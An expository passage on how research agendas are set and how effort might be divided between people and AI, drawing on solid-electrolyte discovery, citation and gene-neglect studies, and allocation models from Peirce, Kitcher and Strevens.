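# Dividing scientific research between people and AI: who chooses the questions

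## What choosing a research question involves

A research agenda is the set of questions that a person, group or field pursues, together with the effort each question gets. Every agenda leaves out most of the questions worth asking, because there aren't enough people, instruments and money to answer them all. Until recently, people both set the agenda and did the work. In some fields, AI systems now do much of the work, including writing code, analysing data, running laboratory robots and proving theorems. Some systems have also begun to suggest what to study next.

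Most of these systems run on language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and summarise papers. An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and tools, such as a search engine or a robot arm, and plans and acts over many steps. Both need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute costs money, so whoever sets a research agenda has to ration it, along with laboratory time and people's time.

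Research breaks down roughly into seven steps, and each contains a decision.

| Step | What someone must decide | Who usually decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Set an area | Which broad problem deserves people and money | Governments, funders, firms |
| Form a question | What exactly to find out | Scientists; supervisors, for their students |
| Allocate effort | How much time, money and compute each question gets | Funders and their reviewers, heads of laboratories, managers in firms |
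| Carry out the work | Which method to use and what to measure next | Scientists, students and technicians, and increasingly software |
| Check it | What counts as good enough evidence | The team, then journal reviewers, then other groups |
| Select what to report | Which results to publish and which to leave in a notebook | Scientists and supervisors, with editors; firms, where results have commercial value |
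| Read and build on it | Which findings to trust and use | Other scientists |

The order is loose in practice. A failed check can send a team back to its question, or out of the area altogether.

### The search for a solid battery electrolyte

When a battery charges or discharges, ions (charged atoms) move through its electrolyte. In today's lithium-ion batteries, the electrolyte is a flammable liquid. A solid one would be safer and might let batteries store more energy. A government or carmaker that funds the search for a solid electrolyte has chosen an area of research, but nobody has yet formed a research question.

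In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, King (2026) lists criteria for a useful question, including that it be open, answerable, specific enough to guide work and important enough to justify the cost. "Find a better solid electrolyte" is not specific enough, because someone still has to define "better". The obvious measure is ionic conductivity, which is how easily ions move through a material. *OBELiX* (2025), a dataset of measured conductivities, sets the threshold for a fast conductor at 1 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm), which is comparable to the conductivity of liquids.

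Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) stress in *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* that high conductivity alone does not make an electrolyte practical. The material must also block electrons, stay stable against both electrodes, resist cracking and be suitable for manufacturing, and no known family of materials meets all these requirements. Sulfides can conduct as well as liquids but react with moisture. Oxides are stable and rigid, but they are brittle and make poor contact with other solids. Polymers are easy to process but often conduct too little at room temperature. Two chemists looking for a better electrolyte might therefore ask different questions, such as which sulfide survives humid air or which oxide a factory could make cheaply, and answering one may not help answer the other. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the same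 search as their running example in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They point out that putting conductivity ahead of stability, manufacturability or recyclability is a human choice, which an AI system inherits.

The next step is to allocate effort, and some tasks require far more of it than others. Cheng and colleagues describe a computational screen that narrowed about 700,000 lithium-containing crystals to about 130 candidates. It relied on fast simulations that systematically underestimate the barriers to ion movement, so some of the 130 will conduct ions less well than predicted. Making and testing one new electrolyte can take months to years, according to *OBELiX*, so someone has to pick a handful. Software can already help set the cut-offs. In *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026), an agent generated 500 hypothetical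 lithium compounds and suggested thresholds for screening them, which human researchers then reviewed.

Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, went further and let agents choose what a robotic laboratory would make. People chose the family of materials (lithium chlorides with the spinel crystal structure), the goal of high conductivity and the first 77 samples. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then proposed 263 of the campaign's 352 samples, over 53 days in November and December 2025, and people added the remaining 12. Furnace space was scarce because a heating cycle took 21 hours on average and each of the two furnaces held at most six samples.

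The team counted a sample as a success if it conducted above 0.05 mS/cm and consisted of more than 80% spinel, with no large unexplained signal in its X-ray pattern. None of the first 77 samples qualified, but they served partly to test the equipment and supply starting data, so they are a poor measure of what human chemists can do. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%), which is encouraging but limited evidence of improvement. The best compositions reached about 0.14 mS/cm, a seventh of the threshold for a fast conductor.

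A verifier is a procedure that tests whether a result is correct, such as a proof checker, a benchmark score or an experiment. Verifiers differ greatly in speed. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, responds within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation on a candidate material takes hours and gives only a proxy for its stability. A synthesis can take months, and someone must still interpret the outcome. The robotic laboratory had two verifiers, X-ray diffraction and an electrical measurement. The agents often attributed differences in conductivity to the ordering of metal ions in the crystal, but neither verifier could show whether this explanation was right.

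Published results are a selective record of research. Cheng and colleagues report that failed syntheses and poor conductors rarely appear in any structured form, and this omission loses useful information. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed reactions. The model chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did.

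The last step feeds back into the first ones. Cheng and colleagues describe a database of 3,736 solid electrolytes with measured conductivities. Papers in the field often omit the pressure, the density of the sample or even the exact temperature, which readers need to compare conductivities properly. A team that goes to such a database for its next idea will find much more about conductivity than about manufacture, and will probably ask another question about conductivity.

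### Agenda-setting and execution

The first three steps are agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions to pursue and how much effort each gets. Carrying out the work and checking it are execution, which means research on a question someone has already chosen. The distinction comes from the philosopher Khosrowi. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* divides a researcher's job into planning and doing, and argues that AI developers have started to move from automating the doing to automating the planning.

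Khosrowi's leading example of execution is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. But people posed the problem, and King says that people also choose the training data and the measure of success for predictive models generally. Khosrowi thinks this arrangement tends to work when the problem has clear boundaries, good data exist, the space of possible answers is too large for people to search, and nobody has a strong hunch about where to look.

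Execution in this sense can be very hard. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model answered a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, disproving his conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. King describes the model's construction as surprising and says that experts had missed it.

Herbert Simon separated well-structured problems, which have clear goals and success criteria, from ill-structured ones, which somebody must first formulate. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) applies this distinction to AI as a possible division of labour between problem-solving and problem-finding. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) called solving a specified problem the "easy problem" of science and coming up with it the "hard problem". They judged the hard problem to be beyond the algorithms of the time.

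Each time the agents in the spinel campaign picked a composition, they decided how to use limited furnace space, which is agenda-setting on a small scale. But they could not change the campaign's goal. One mixture, containing manganese, iron, yttrium and indium, conducted unusually well, but 15 to 30% of it was a different, non-spinel material. The agents hypothesized that this impurity was partly responsible, since compounds of that kind are known to be fast conductors. But their instructions prioritized spinels, so they ran further experiments to try to remove it, and never managed to do so while keeping the conductivity high. A chemist in charge of the agenda could have considered whether the impurity was more worth studying.

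### Pursuitworthiness

Pursuitworthiness is how much a question deserves effort now, whether or not its expected answer proves true. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) traces the concept to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) from pursuing it (working on it). Pursuing a theory includes stating it precisely, drawing out its consequences and testing them, all of which a scientist can do without believing it.

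Laudan's distinction explains how a new theory can gain support even though it nearly always starts with less evidence than the established one. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, they would never do the work that might support a new one. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, most research favoured stomach acid as the cause. Scientists had good reason not to accept the bacterial theory yet, but they also had good reason to test it. The theory turned out to be right, but testing it would have been justified even if it had turned out to be wrong.

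Conversely, a result can be well established and leave little to do. Fischer takes two cases from Thomas Nickles. David Hilbert's work on the algebraic theory of invariants solved a long-standing problem and closed a research programme. Watson and Crick's structure of DNA also solved one, but it opened a new field because it suggested how genetic material copies itself.

It is harder to say how anyone can tell in advance which ideas are worth pursuing. Laudan's rule was to follow whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest. Fischer objects that a new idea has no record to judge, and that a tradition's past rate of solving problems need not continue. Particle physicists, for example, have searched for new particles since the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012 without a conclusive finding. That record looks poor, but it does not settle what a more powerful collider would find.

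A second approach goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses arrive in a flood while testing each one is expensive. It treats the choice as a matter of cost and benefit. For a research project *R*,

PW(*R*) = EEG(*R*) − C(*R*)

where PW is pursuitworthiness, C is cost and EEG is expected epistemic gain: the value for knowledge of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. Take two electrolyte projects with invented numbers. Adjusting a known sulfide has an 80% chance of a gain worth 10 and costs 5, so it scores 8 − 5 = 3. Trying an unexplored family has a 10% chance of a gain worth 200 and costs 12, so it scores 20 − 12 = 8. The second project is the better choice even though it will probably fail. (The example counts failure as worth nothing. Ruling out a hypothesis usually has some value too.)

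Nobody can fill in such numbers with confidence, because knowledge and money have no common unit, and in basic research nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. Fischer therefore uses the formula mainly to organise arguments. It is a clear guide when two projects have the same cost or the same expected benefit, but helps much less when one project is higher in both. The answer also depends on the researcher. A question that is well worth a field's effort can be a bad choice for a chemist who lacks the sealed, air-free equipment it requires.

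A question's pursuitworthiness also differs from the likelihood that somebody will research it. This distinction matters for AI systems that learn from published papers to forecast what scientists will study next. Scientists may be about to combine two topics because money is plentiful or because two well-connected institutes are close, and Khosrowi points out that neither fact makes the combination worth pursuing.

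### Whether AI can choose, does choose and should choose

Debates about AI and research agendas often mix up three questions, one of which is whether AI can choose well. Answering it requires comparing AI with people, whose own record is modest. Jamie Shaw, whose work Fischer discusses, looked at studies that compare reviewers' scores with the later success of papers and proposals. Shaw concluded that success is somewhat predictable over less than five years but not beyond, so choosing among proposals for research without a deadline is a matter of taste. Fischer disputes the last step, arguing that basic research has deadlines too, because a field that waits too long for its next experiment may lose the people who could run it. If Shaw is right about the limits of prediction, an AI system would not have to be very good to match the experts, but proving that it had beaten them could take many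 years.

Whether AI currently chooses research questions depends on who holds authority, and a system may have more or less authority than its judgement warrants. In the spinel campaign, agents chose three-quarters of the samples, while people chose the material, the goal and the budget. Bisht and colleagues find the same pattern in several celebrated AI discoveries, where researchers specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success. AI can also influence the choice without having authority, since a forecast of what scientists will study may change what they study, as Khosrowi warns.

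Whether AI can choose research questions does not settle whether it should. King writes that an AI system can estimate how far an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty but "cannot autonomously determine which human needs should receive priority". "Cannot" here seems to mean "should not", since a language model will rank human needs for anyone who asks. The dispute is over what authority that ranking has. Khosrowi sets out, without endorsing it, the view that people must decide what is significant however good the machines become. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* raises the practical worry that scientists who hand daily problem-solving to AI may lose the expertise they need to find problems.

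## How limited human attention shapes research agendas

Attention is the limited time people have to search, think, check and read. Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, argues that it gets scarcer as information becomes more plentiful. He compares this to his neighbours' pet rabbits, which bred until lettuce became scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length, including Simon's point that information mostly uses up its readers' time. For example, a scientist writes a paper once, but everyone who reads it spends time on it.

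Because their attention is limited, scientists sensibly specialise, read the well-known papers first, choose projects that will probably work and study things for which tools already exist. Together, these habits shape a field's agenda without anyone intending it, and leave some questions unasked.

### Training time

People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls the result the "burden of knowledge". New inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, writes the cost of an inventor's education as

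E = (*bD*)^ε

where *D* is the depth of an area (how much there is to learn), *b* is the share of it that one person learns, and ε is a positive number that controls how steeply the cost rises. If depth doubles and people spend no more on education, each of them covers half as much of the area. In the model, an invention requires knowledge of the whole area, so inventors who each cover 40% of it have to work in threes.

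Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people. Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields from one patent to the next. The inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, and Jones accepts that other causes could explain any one of these trends. The three trends together are harder to explain in other ways, because longer study should otherwise make people's knowledge broader.

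Inventors in nearly every area got their first patent at about 29, even though drug patents had twice as many inventors each as patents for amusement devices. Jones's explanation is that people consider how hard an area is to learn when they choose one, and crowd into the easier ones until the extra competition cancels the advantage. Training time therefore affects which areas people enter as well as how they work once there.

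Specialization probably hinders forming questions more than any other step of research, since a narrow specialist is less likely to notice a problem that spans two specialities. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example of an invention that needed several specialists. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was possibly the only person in the world who did. Patents record the teams that formed, so they cannot be used to count the questions across specialities that nobody thought to ask.

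### Reading

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked at what happens to a field's reading when it publishes more. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, citations moved towards the most-cited papers as the field grew:

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
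|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also became harder to displace as fields grew. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. Their model gives a correlation of 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the smaller field, a paper typically took nine years to reach the most-cited 0.1%, if it got there, which is consistent with readers gradually finding it through other papers' references. In the larger field, it took less than a year, so papers that did not catch on immediately rarely did so later.

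Chu and Evans propose two ways that limited attention holds back new ideas. First, overloaded reviewers and readers judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. Second, new ideas compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far.

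The share of papers that disrupted earlier work fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. This is the least certain of the results, because longer reference lists make later papers more likely to cite both.

The evidence is correlational, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. They did find that field size matters even after accounting for the passage of time. Established scholars also cited the famous papers more when their field was publishing more, so the pattern is not just a habit of newcomers. But a citation is only a rough sign of reading, since authors often cite a classic to show where their work belongs. If the overload explanation is right, attention runs short at the last step of research, when scientists read and build on results,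 and unfamiliar papers don't get followed up.

### Career risk

Hiring and promotion committees also have limited attention. Counting a candidate's papers and citations is much quicker than reading the papers, and Chu and Evans describe publishing many articles within a set period as the surest path to tenure. This affects what scientists work on, because a project that fails could leave them with no papers for a committee to count.

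Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured the resulting caution in biomedical chemistry. They used 6.4 million abstracts and treated two chemicals as linked once both had appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated a known one. Another 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, even though possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Most of those possible links are surely worthless, but the number of good ones probably grew too.

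Novelty brought more citations. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 on average, those with a new link 11.00 and those with a new chemical 12.90. But a project's expected citations also depend on its chance of leading to a publication. If a repeat project has an 80% chance, a project on a new link needs a 61% chance to match its expected citations, and one on a new chemical needs 52%. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed so often, and conclude that the extra citations don't make up for the risk. This is their judgement, because their data contain no failed projects from which to measure success rates. Some scientists take the risk anyway, perhaps for recognition: articles by winners of 137 scientific prizes contained more new links and new chemicals than the average article.

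Research choices that are safe for a career may slow science. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) compared strategies by how many experiments each needed to uncover a given share of the network of links. The team tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Staying close to well-studied molecules worked in a new field, where many experiments reveal something, but wasted effort in a mature one. The efficient strategies became riskier over time, whereas real scientists had become more conservative. The science writer Philip Ball describes the conservative choices as generally far from optimal.

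The size of that shortfall depends on how success is measured. The target was the set of links that scientists had eventually found, with trivial and important links counted equally. The comparison is therefore better evidence that scientists repeat themselves too much in mature fields than of how much faster they could make discoveries. The neglected questions are mostly about less central molecules and distant connections between them. Scientists also repeat each other's unpublished failures, and Rzhetsky and colleagues found that publishing more of these failures would speed up discovery.

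### Familiar genes

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and most research on them concerns a small fraction. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Some of this focus is justified. The most-studied genes were three to five times more likely than others to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in studies that compare many people's genomes. But they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

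Stoeger and colleagues could predict much of the difference in how much scientists study each gene from 15 physical, chemical and biological features, including the gene's length and how much RNA and protein cells make from it. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.61. Scientists had already suspected that these features made genes easier or harder to study with older methods. When the team added the number of papers on related genes in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87. So scientists still study the genes that were convenient to study decades ago, in people or in mice and flies. Even research funded by US government grants for exploratory or innovative work had the same skew, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that studying every gene properly would take at least five decades at the current rate.

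Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, yet research still concentrates on genes that were already well studied. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) found that experiments do detect neglected genes, but scientists drop them when selecting what to report. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed significantly in at least one experiment, while the titles and abstracts named only 161. An abstract has room for very few names, but the ones scientists chose were genes that were already well studied. Later papers that cited these studies did much the same.

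Fear of being ignored seems a poor reason to drop less-studied genes, since papers on them have tended to receive more citations since 2001. This fits the citation figures from biomedical chemistry but, like them, covers only projects that led to a paper. Practical convenience may matter more. Scientists were more likely to highlight a gene if a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene) for it. Richardson and colleagues cautiously suggest that laboratories make such tools for the genes they already study.

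The neglect extends to serious diseases. A US government programme identified genes as promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs, but 44% of them had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early in the pandemic, scientists likewise passed over genes flagged in genome-wide data unless those genes were already well studied. Drug developers also return to familiar proteins. In *The clinical trials puzzle*, a model that reproduces the observed number of drugs per target has developers testing only about 21 new targets a year, while a single protein attracts 175 drugs.

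### Why concentration can be efficient

If every scientist studied something different, nobody would have the tools or knowledge to check anyone else's results. A gene with thousands of papers has standard reagents and plenty of people who would notice a mistake. Some of the 85.8% of links that repeated known ones must have been replications and refinements, which make the new links more trustworthy. Focused work can also be original. Winners of the most prestigious prizes were especially likely to find new links within an established cluster of chemicals, where a community was ready to take them up.

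Self-interest does not always lead scientists to crowd onto the same problems. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) use economic models to show that scientists who seek recognition can spread themselves efficiently across problems, although nothing guarantees it.

Shared focus also has drawbacks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to solve complex modelling problems. The researchers varied how efficiently information could spread within each group. The groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions, probably because their members did not all settle early on the same decent answer. But the organisers set the problems, so the result applies more directly to the choice of methods than to the choice of questions.

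Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers shift their attention when the evidence changes. Chu and Evans want fields to concentrate more on promising new ideas. The gene studies suggest that attention shifts slowly. The number of papers on each gene in 2011–2015 correlated at 0.84 with the number in earlier years. Stoeger and colleagues identified only six genes with a strong recent rise, which they attributed to new recognition of the genes' medical importance. This focus seems inefficient, since genome-wide experiments keep pointing to other genes.

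### What cheap AI labour could change

By Simon's test, an information system saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. An AI system that reads a thousand papers and returns one page passes, but an agent that generates a thousand hypotheses for a team to read fails, as do the AI writing tools that have helped increase the number of papers.

AI can most easily relax the limits set by training time and reading. Agents can read papers that nobody cites. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) note that AI tools already help scientists absorb and prioritise new literature. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article based on interviews with ten of the company's staff, describes agents that make connections across disciplines that no single researcher would have time to trace.

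But someone still has to judge the output. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead the company's work on a hypothesis-generating agent, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report, and that finding it can take deep expertise. The burden of knowledge then returns when people check the work. Proof assistants remove much of this burden in mathematics, but they do not give mathematicians more time to understand a proof or decide what to do with it. Thang Luong, another researcher at the company, calls this problem "proof indigestion".

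Cheap AI labour could make risky projects less daunting. If an agent can try an unusual idea in a few days, a doctoral student no longer has to risk a year on it. Agents could also write up failed attempts, which scientists seldom find worth their time. The gain is largest for work done entirely on a computer. Experiments with cells will still have to wait for the cells to grow, and committees that count papers will still reward the scientists who publish the most.

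An agent could also go through all 18,295 genes and make a case for the neglected ones at the stage where scientists drop them, but it could not supply the missing reagents. It might also neglect the same genes as scientists do, since a model trained on the literature has learned most about the genes that dominate it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents tuned for caution can drift towards "the safe and the known".

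Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as the product of productivity at four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. A very low value for testing therefore lowers the total however good the questions are. Read literally, the formula also implies that a tenfold improvement in generating questions gives ten times as much science, even if testing does not improve. That seems too optimistic for any field whose laboratories are already full.

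## Models of how research effort should be divided

Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of how to divide research effort well. The older models divide researchers among rival approaches, and some newer ones add AI. All of these models leave out a great deal, but they show what a good division depends on, and most of the calculations are easy to check by hand.

### Equal returns

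Charles Sanders Peirce published an early model of how to divide research effort in 1879. His own research included timing pendulums to measure gravity, and his worked example shows how to divide the available time between swinging a pendulum one way up and swinging it the other. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads Peirce's note as an economic model of choosing research projects and adds that it has a claim to be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

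Peirce's model assumes that as knowledge of a subject gets fuller and more precise, each further improvement is worth less and takes more work. Peirce gave the example of the chemist William Hyde Wollaston, who made major discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's day could not find anything as interesting. Beyond some point, more work on a question is therefore a waste, however good the question was at the start.

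Peirce put the resulting rule in plain words in a short passage of his collected papers, *§23. Economy of Research*. A researcher should begin with the study that pays best and continue until it pays no better than starting another. The researcher should then advance both together until a third study pays equally well, and so on. In simplified symbols, the split is right when

*U*₁/*V*₁ = *U*₂/*V*₂ = *U*₃/*V*₃ = …

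where *U* is the usefulness of a small improvement in the answer to each question and *V* is its cost. If one ratio is higher than the others, moving some effort to that question gains more than it loses.

Peirce therefore advised funders to keep using the trained people and instruments they already have, but to spend new money mainly on new fields, where returns are still high. Research on human genes has done roughly the opposite, since it still favours familiar genes.

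The rule needs adjusting when questions are related. If one piece of knowledge can replace another, having the first makes the second less worth pursuing. If two pieces are useful only together, as with the conductivity and stability of a solid electrolyte, both are worth studying further.

Peirce also warned that the theory applies to people who want the truth, and that the economics are entirely different for those who want personal distinction.

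### A hundred researchers and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher applied similar reasoning to a whole community in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either take X-ray pictures of it or build models and see which ones fit. If every chemist sensibly picks the method more likely to work, nobody tries the other one, which is bad for the group.

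In Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each extra person adds less. The group does best when the last researcher on each method adds the same amount. Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between methods A and B, with these invented chances of success when *n* people work on them:

*P*_A(*n*) = 0.6(1 − e^(−0.05*n*))

*P*_B(*n*) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.05*n*))

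A's chance of success never exceeds 60% and B's never exceeds 30%, however many people join. At most one of them can be right, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two.

| Researchers on A and B | Group's chance of success | Gain from one more person on A | Gain from one more person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.02 percentage points | 1.5 points |
| 72 and 28 | 0.81 | 0.08 points | 0.36 points |
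| 57 and 43 | 0.83 | 0.17 points | 0.17 points |
| 50 and 50 | 0.83 | 0.24 points | 0.12 points |

The best split sets the two slopes equal, 0.03e^(−0.05*n*) = 0.015e^(−0.05(100 − *n*)), which gives A ln 2/0.05, or about 14, more researchers than B. A is twice as promising as B but should get only about a third more researchers. An even split is almost as good, but leaving B with nobody is much worse.

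Kitcher argued that motives that seem unworthy of a scientist, such as ambition, can lead to a better division of work than a pure wish to be right. Suppose researchers care only about credit, and everyone on the winning method gets an equal share. Someone on a crowded method has a good chance of a small share, so people move to B until the expected shares are equal, with about 72 people on the favourite and 28 on B. The group's chance of success is then 0.81, far better than if everyone had backed the favourite.

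Method A is still too crowded with 72 researchers. If one of them moved to B, B's chance of success would rise by 0.36 points and A's would fall by only about 0.08, but that researcher would expect slightly less credit. Part of the credit people get by joining A is taken from those already there, which doesn't benefit the group.

The model's weakest assumption is that every researcher knows the two curves. Real researchers disagree about a method's prospects, and some disagreement helps, because it spreads them across methods even if none of them cares about credit. The model also assumes that researchers are interchangeable and don't change their minds as results come in, and it takes the goal as given. Kitcher later wrote about who should choose the goals in his work on "well-ordered science".

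### The priority rule

Scientists usually give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens defended this custom in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that repeating a discovery brings society little, so rewarding second place would attract people to work that is unlikely to matter. In *A Quest for Knowledge* (2024), the economists Carnehl and Schneider summarise his claim as the idea that priority can allocate resources efficiently across approaches.

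We can test this with the two-method example by supposing that A and B could both succeed, independently of each other, and that a second success is worthless. B then helps only if A fails, so the best split moves from 57 on A and 43 on B to about 63 and 37, with a 0.68 chance of at least one success. The priority rule does push people towards A, because anyone working on B gets nothing if A succeeds first.

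Whether the rule pushes researchers by the right amount depends on how the winners share the credit. These figures assume that if both methods succeed, each is equally likely to be first. If researchers get credit in proportion to what they personally add to their method's chance of winning, the rule produces a split of about 59 and 41, which is better than the 57 and 43 produced by rewarding every success. If the winners share equally, however, the rule moves the split from 72 and 28 to about 80 and 20, which is further from the best one. The loss is small, since the chance of success is still 0.67. So Strevens's argument works in this example if credit tracks individual contributions, which are hard to judge from a list of authors.

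### Unknown landscapes

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, researchers choose among a few approaches whose prospects are known. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon dropped that assumption in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). As Carnehl and Schneider describe this line of work, each location in a landscape represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents the approach's significance, which nobody knows in advance.

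Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring such a landscape with two hills. Their "followers" moved toward the best nearby approach that somebody had already tried, while their "mavericks" avoided approaches that others had tried. The mavericks found the peaks much more reliably, and adding some to a population of followers improved the results. This seemed to show that science needs a mix of people, including some who deliberately do something different.

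Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed this in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). They traced the conclusions to errors in the original study and showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. Weisberg and Muldoon also had not shown that a mixed population was better than a uniform one with a good search rule. Alexander and colleagues then tried more rugged landscapes, where neighbouring approaches can differ greatly in significance. On such landscapes, another scientist's success is a poor guide, so learning from colleagues may not help.

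These simulations therefore provide weak support for funding mavericks. Their fixed landscape also ignores how answering one research question changes the value and difficulty of neighbouring ones. Real publications, such as those in biomedical chemistry, provide better evidence that scientists are too cautious.

### Dividing work between people and AI

People and AI systems differ in their cost, their numbers and what they do well. Economists' standard tool for dividing work between unequal workers is comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other work than it would for someone else. Even a worker who is worse than another at every task can have a comparative advantage in some of them.

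Suppose that in a day an agent can check 100 calculations or plan 4 experiments, while a scientist can check 1 calculation or plan 2 experiments. The agent is better at both, but it gives up checking 25 calculations for each experiment it plans. The scientist gives up only half a calculation per experiment, so the scientist should plan experiments.

This argument needs agents to be scarce. If a laboratory can cheaply run as many as it likes, agents can do both jobs, and the scientist should do whatever still requires a person. Human hours are then the main thing to ration, and the sensible way to compare projects is by their value per human hour. The following example, also invented, compares a result that a machine can check, such as a proof, with one that takes an experiment:

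| | Machine-checkable result | Experimental result |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | 1 | 20 |
| Human hours without AI | 40 | 50 |
| Value per human hour without AI | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Human hours with AI | 2 | 50 |
| Value per human hour with AI | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Without AI, the experiment yields 16 times as much value for the time spent. With AI, the machine-checkable result yields more, so a group that wants the most from its time should switch to it. Both questions are as important as before, and AI has changed only the time required in the formula for pursuitworthiness.

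This advantage is easily lost, though. With 1,000 human hours, the group could produce 500 machine-checkable results worth 500 in total or 20 experimental ones worth 400. An extra half hour of reading per machine-checkable result, for a total of 2.5 human hours each, would cancel the advantage, and any more would make experimental work the better choice again. The 500 results are also unlikely to be equally valuable, since they are all of the same kind. By Peirce's rule, the group should shift hours to machine-checkable work only until the next result is worth 0.8, when both kinds of work give 0.4 per hour. If the group treats every machine-checkable result as worth 1, it will keep shifting hours well past that point.

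Human hours are also rarely the only scarce input. A field that is short of furnaces, as the spinel campaign was, should rank projects by value per furnace hour as well as per human hour, and the two rankings may differ.

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues assume that some tasks will stay hard for AI over roughly the next ten years, especially those that have little data and depend on judgement. They expect people to keep doing those tasks with help from AI. In the March 2026 revision, they expect larger gains in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where surprising observations are rare. They also rate AI more highly for designing things than for generating questions. If they are right, AI will reduce the human work needed to answer some questions much more than others, and research agendas will move towards the questions that need less of it. Under comparative advantage, however,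 people could still do the tasks that depend on judgement even if AI were better at them, as long as AI is scarce and people are at a greater disadvantage in everything else.

### Novel and incremental questions

Researchers also have to decide how far to go beyond what people already know. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" because good scientists pick the most important problems they think they can solve. Carnehl and Schneider turned this idea into a model in which a problem's importance and difficulty both depend on existing knowledge.

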